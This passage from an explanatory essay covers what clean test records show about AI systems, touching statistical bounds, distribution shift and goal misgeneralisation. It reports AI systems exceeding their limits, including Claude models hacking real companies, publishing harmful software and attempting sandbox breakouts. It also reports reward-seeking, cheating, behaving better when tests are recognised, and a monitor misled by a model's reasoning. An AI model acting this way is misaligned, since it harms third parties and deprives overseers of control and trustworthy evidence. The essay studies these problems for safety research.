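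1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24

Further tests cannot rule out a similar surprise at some larger n, but a proof can.

Georgiev and colleagues also obtained proofs for some constructions. One of their problems was to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space where arithmetic wraps round at a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a construction by working with particular primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction works in general, including for infinitely many primes that nobody tested. A third, AlphaProof, wrote that proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

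A proof guarantees only the stated property, and only if its assumptions hold. A proof that a program's output is always in order would hold for GenProg's program that returns an empty list, so the proof must also show that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A proof that a sorting network is correct assumes that each comparison works, which may not be true on a chip that overheats.

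## What passing tests in the training range shows about an AI system

Proving that a system works correctly requires a precise statement of what it must do. Nobody has such a statement for an AI system that answers almost any request, so developers rely mainly on tests.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases at random. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that

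p < 3/n

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in the tested range is below 0.1%. A developer who needs to show, with the same confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a million must run about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The 3/n rule applies only if the developer did not use the same tests to choose the system. Suppose 1,000 candidates each fail in 0.2% of cases. Each has about a 0.25% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so two or three will probably pass by luck, even though their failure rate is twice the 0.1% limit the rule gives. The Occam bound corrects for this selection using the number of candidates.

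The bound covers only the mix of cases the testers drew from. If 1% of real use lies outside that mix, and the system might always fail there, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1% (0.99 × 0.1% + 1%). Running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 would lower it only to about 1.01%, because nearly all of it comes from the untested 1%.

### What theory can say when conditions change

A difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in use is a *distribution shift*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for systems that answer yes-or-no questions:

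error in use ≤ error in testing + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how much the mix of inputs in testing differs from the mix in use. Two rules that the system could have learned may disagree more often on one mix than on the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. If one pair disagrees on 2% of test inputs and 12% of inputs in use, ½d is at least 0.1. Researchers can estimate ½d without knowing the right answers.

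The term λ is the lowest sum of error in testing and error in use that any single learnable rule can achieve. If one rule works well in both, λ is small. Measuring λ requires knowing the right answers in the new conditions, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

An extreme case shows why the λ term is necessary. Suppose a system must judge whether a computer command is acceptable. Every command is acceptable in testing, where it runs on a simulated machine, but unacceptable in use, where it runs on someone else's real machine. If the screens look identical in both settings, d is zero, but every rule that is right in testing is wrong in use. λ is therefore 1, and a system that made no errors in testing can be wrong every time in use.

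The bound can also be far above the actual error in use. A large neural network can represent so many rules that some pair of them will agree on nearly all test inputs and disagree on most inputs in use. This makes ½d large even if the rule the network learned works well on both kinds of input.

### When abilities extend but the goal does not

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which the coin it had to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same score in every training level, so training did not favour one over the other.

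In a language model, the unintended goal could be to get a high score. Developers now train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model grades the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *reward-seeking* model does what it predicts the grader will reward. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves just like one that has the goal they intended.

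To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

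The grader and the users must have opposite preferences, because otherwise a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

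| Version of o3 | Believed that the grader rewards completing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's coding style also rose on average during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

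These versions of o3 were not the one OpenAI released, and the evaluations mostly covered coding. The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show why one is more reward-seeking.

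### Why varied training can favour an unwanted strategy

Training the game-playing agent on levels with the coin in different places would select against always running to the right. But Højmark and colleagues point out that varied tasks may not eliminate reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward can score well on all of them.

Varied training may even help reward-seeking spread. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis, based on a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning, which could help researchers test such arguments.

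A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeds in it by 1.1. A general strategy that works in every environment starts with a thousandth of the weight of a habit that works in only one. After 100 rounds in that one environment, both have grown about 13,800-fold, so the general strategy still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If developers instead divide the 100 rounds equally among ten environments, including that one, the general strategy grows just as much, but the habit grows only 2.6-fold and ends with about a fifth of the general strategy's weight.

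Variety in the training tests favours general strategies over narrow habits, and it does so for the same reason whether the strategy is to please the grader or to do what the user wants. While those two strategies earn equal scores, variety does not favour one over the other, so it matters how likely each was before training. A model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes this effect. In the model, a pattern of thought spreads if it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, but its prior likelihood also affects the outcome. If the grader is flawed, pleasing it scores higher than doing what the user wants whenever it rewards something the developers did not want.

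Some traits spread without causing high scores. In evolutionary biology, the Price equation gives the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + transmission

Here w is fitness, w̄ is its average, and Cov(w, z) measures how strongly the trait and fitness vary together. The transmission term covers differences between parents and offspring. The first term is positive whenever the trait tends to occur with high fitness, whether or not the trait contributes to that fitness.

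*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems while tracking features of its internal activity. They froze the part of the network that produced these features, which removed the transmission term. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a trait that accompanies success, much as a mutation hitchhikes in a population of bacteria.

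Training can also weaken a response that is seldom needed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used games in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes the better choice. Reinforcement learning generally improved the models' decisions, closing 74% to 95% of the gap between the original model and the best possible policy on new problems. But when the hammer was rarely the better choice, training cut the model's already small probability of choosing it by a quarter to a half.

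Each reward for using the key makes the model less likely to try the hammer, because the probabilities of its possible actions add up to 1. This differs from the neutral decay of an unused gene, which happens without selection against the gene. If a model tries the hammer once in 1,000 attempts and training compares 16 attempts at a time, about 98% of the comparisons contain no attempt with the hammer, so they cannot reward its use.

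### How far trained habits spread

An AI system can carry both good and bad habits well beyond the tasks on which it learned them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines.

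In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a narrower effect. They trained a version of the company's AI, Claude, on tasks that rewarded cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks too, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version when a request did not involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. A test that didn't mention grading would have missed this harmful behaviour.

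OpenAI studied whether good behaviour spreads beyond the situations a model is trained on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the company mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness into a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests for cheating and deception, and training without any health or science data improved results on health.

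These experiments are evidence that models learn some general patterns of conduct, similar to compact adaptations in evolution. They also show that it is hard to predict how widely a pattern will apply. Training on insecure code affected almost all of a model's behaviour, while learned cheating stayed mostly within graded tasks. The 53 benchmarks are themselves tests, so OpenAI's result does not show how the model behaves when it sees no sign of being tested.

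### Real systems that models treated as simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find information hidden on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

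Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that everything around them was simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier history, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran the episode from saved points with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

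Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no single cause. One possible cause is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes, and the assumption was correct in those episodes. If this is the explanation, the models took signs of an exercise as a cue that their actions had no real consequences, and the cue became misleading once the internet connection was open, as in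 an evolutionary trap. But such behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training continued, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

The tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic later built simulated scenarios with some of these features. The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise, or tried to break out of a restricted environment during other computing work.

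| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A low rate of misbehaviour in one scenario did not guarantee a low rate in the other. Opus 4.6 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5.1 but tried to break out in more than half of its runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to. In a third scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, none of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs.

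These rates come from tests in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often similar situations occur outside testing, so the rates do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use.

### When a model can recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Similarly, Charles Ofria's digital organisms replicated slowly only when they were in the test environment.

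Suppose a model recognises 99% of a set of 3,000 tests as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 tests are informative. If it passes all 30, and they are typical of real use, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 were informative.

Models sometimes recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and chose the user's. They also cite a study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model that is aware of a grader would not necessarily have acted differently without one.

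An AI system that believes nothing is real can also behave worse in a test than it would in a real setting. In Anthropic's hacking scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. They might have stopped on a real system, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A more realistic scenario would help to distinguish these possibilities, but it is hard to build, partly because messages from simulated people can read as though a language model wrote them.

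Højmark and colleagues reduced this problem by teaching models about the grader through documents before the test. The test could then be an ordinary coding task that did not mention anyone's preferences.

### Is human evolution evidence about AI?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that human evolution is a warning about AI. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and produced people who can travel to the Moon but also use contraception. Human abilities extended far beyond the conditions our ancestors lived in, while what people want became less closely tied to spreading their genes.

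Soares expects something similar from AI. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and mistakes in those lessons show up in practice. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that differs from the one the developers intended. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system's abilities suddenly generalise and its alignment fails to keep up.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. In most animals, death erases nearly everything the brain has learned. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. AI developers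 do not put billions of times more effort into an inner learner than into the outer process that shapes it, and then delete the learner, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of sudden growth in AI.

Pope also disputes that modern humans are a system trained in one environment and used in another. On this view, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, because each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. The objection is good for adult values, which depend heavily on learning, but weaker for traits that genes supply directly. A newborn's liking for sweetness comes from selection in ancestral conditions but now operates in a world full of cheap sugar, much as an insect's reflex operates near a lamp.

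Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, shifted the argument in 2025 to open-ended learning, in which a mind generates ideas, keeps the good ones and builds on them without outside help. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons this way, with essentially the same brains. Byrnes thought the AI models available in early 2025 did not learn this way to any significant degree, so their good behaviour could not show whether an AI system would keep its intended goals while its concepts and options kept changing.

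Pope expects alignment methods to carry over with ordinary engineering work, because changes in how developers build models have seldom made those methods useless, but he sees more risk in AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. Byrnes thinks open-ended learning would be a largely untested condition, and that past success gives little reassurance about it. They disagree partly about how closely future AI systems will resemble those that developers have already tested.

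Human history is a single, peculiar case, so it is weak evidence about how often an AI system's abilities will generalise to new conditions when its intended goals do not. The narrower claim that selection cannot distinguish between designs with equal scores follows from the arithmetic of selection, not from this analogy. It applies to coin-collecting agents and reward-seeking models as much as to organisms.

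### What can justify more trust than a clean record

Wider tests help most when they distinguish a wanted solution from an unwanted one that would otherwise score the same. A few game levels with the coin in a new place show more about the agent's goal than a million levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Anthropic applied the same idea in training by making ordinary tasks impossible and rewarding the model for accepting failure instead of working around the obstacle.

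To measure the effect, Anthropic's researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more impossible tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average score was 5.2 at the midpoint, 2.8 after the additional tasks and 4.1 in the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A limitation of this approach, which Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train, is that someone still had to think of impossible tasks first.

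Knowing how a system works can help predict how it will behave in untested conditions, as it did for Thompson's tone discriminator. Researchers can do a little of this with language models. Højmark and colleagues cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training score. This is better evidence that the representation matters than the model's own account would be. But the method is far from complete, and in the Mythos 5 incident, studies of internal activity gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

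A system can also pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In the earlier example with 3,000 tests, the 1% of untested cases raised the bound on the failure rate to 1.1%. If a detector caught 90% of those cases and a person handled them correctly, the bound would fall to about 0.2%. The 90% is hard to establish, because a detector may miss kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers never imagined. A detector also cannot respond to a difference that does not appear in the input, as in the command example.

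Developers can avoid some unfamiliar cases by restricting a system to conditions they have tested, as engineers do when they specify an operating envelope. But it is easier to restrict temperature and voltage than the requests people make of a general-purpose AI system.

A separate monitor adds more protection if it fails for different reasons from the system it watches. When one of Anthropic's monitors had access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Other monitors that Anthropic recently built to block attempts to leave a restricted environment caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

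Gradual deployment exposes a system to real conditions while limiting the number of people it can harm. If the system doesn't fail in 3,000 supervised uses, its failure rate in similar use is probably below 0.1%. Expanding to 30,000 uses could still produce about 30 failures, which is acceptable only if people would notice them and each would do limited damage. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a small first stage offers little protection. Gradual deployment also doesn't test the system under conditions that arise only in wide use, such as interactions among millions of copies.

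Testing has to continue because both the system and its uses change. After a developer retrains a model, earlier test results apply only as far as the new version behaves like the old one. Reinforcement learning changed how o3 responded to beliefs about its grader within a single training run, so a test early in the run would have been a poor guide to the later model's behaviour.

Outside assessors are beginning to examine training as well as finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.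 The article criticises the arrangement for giving less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence from its reports if it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
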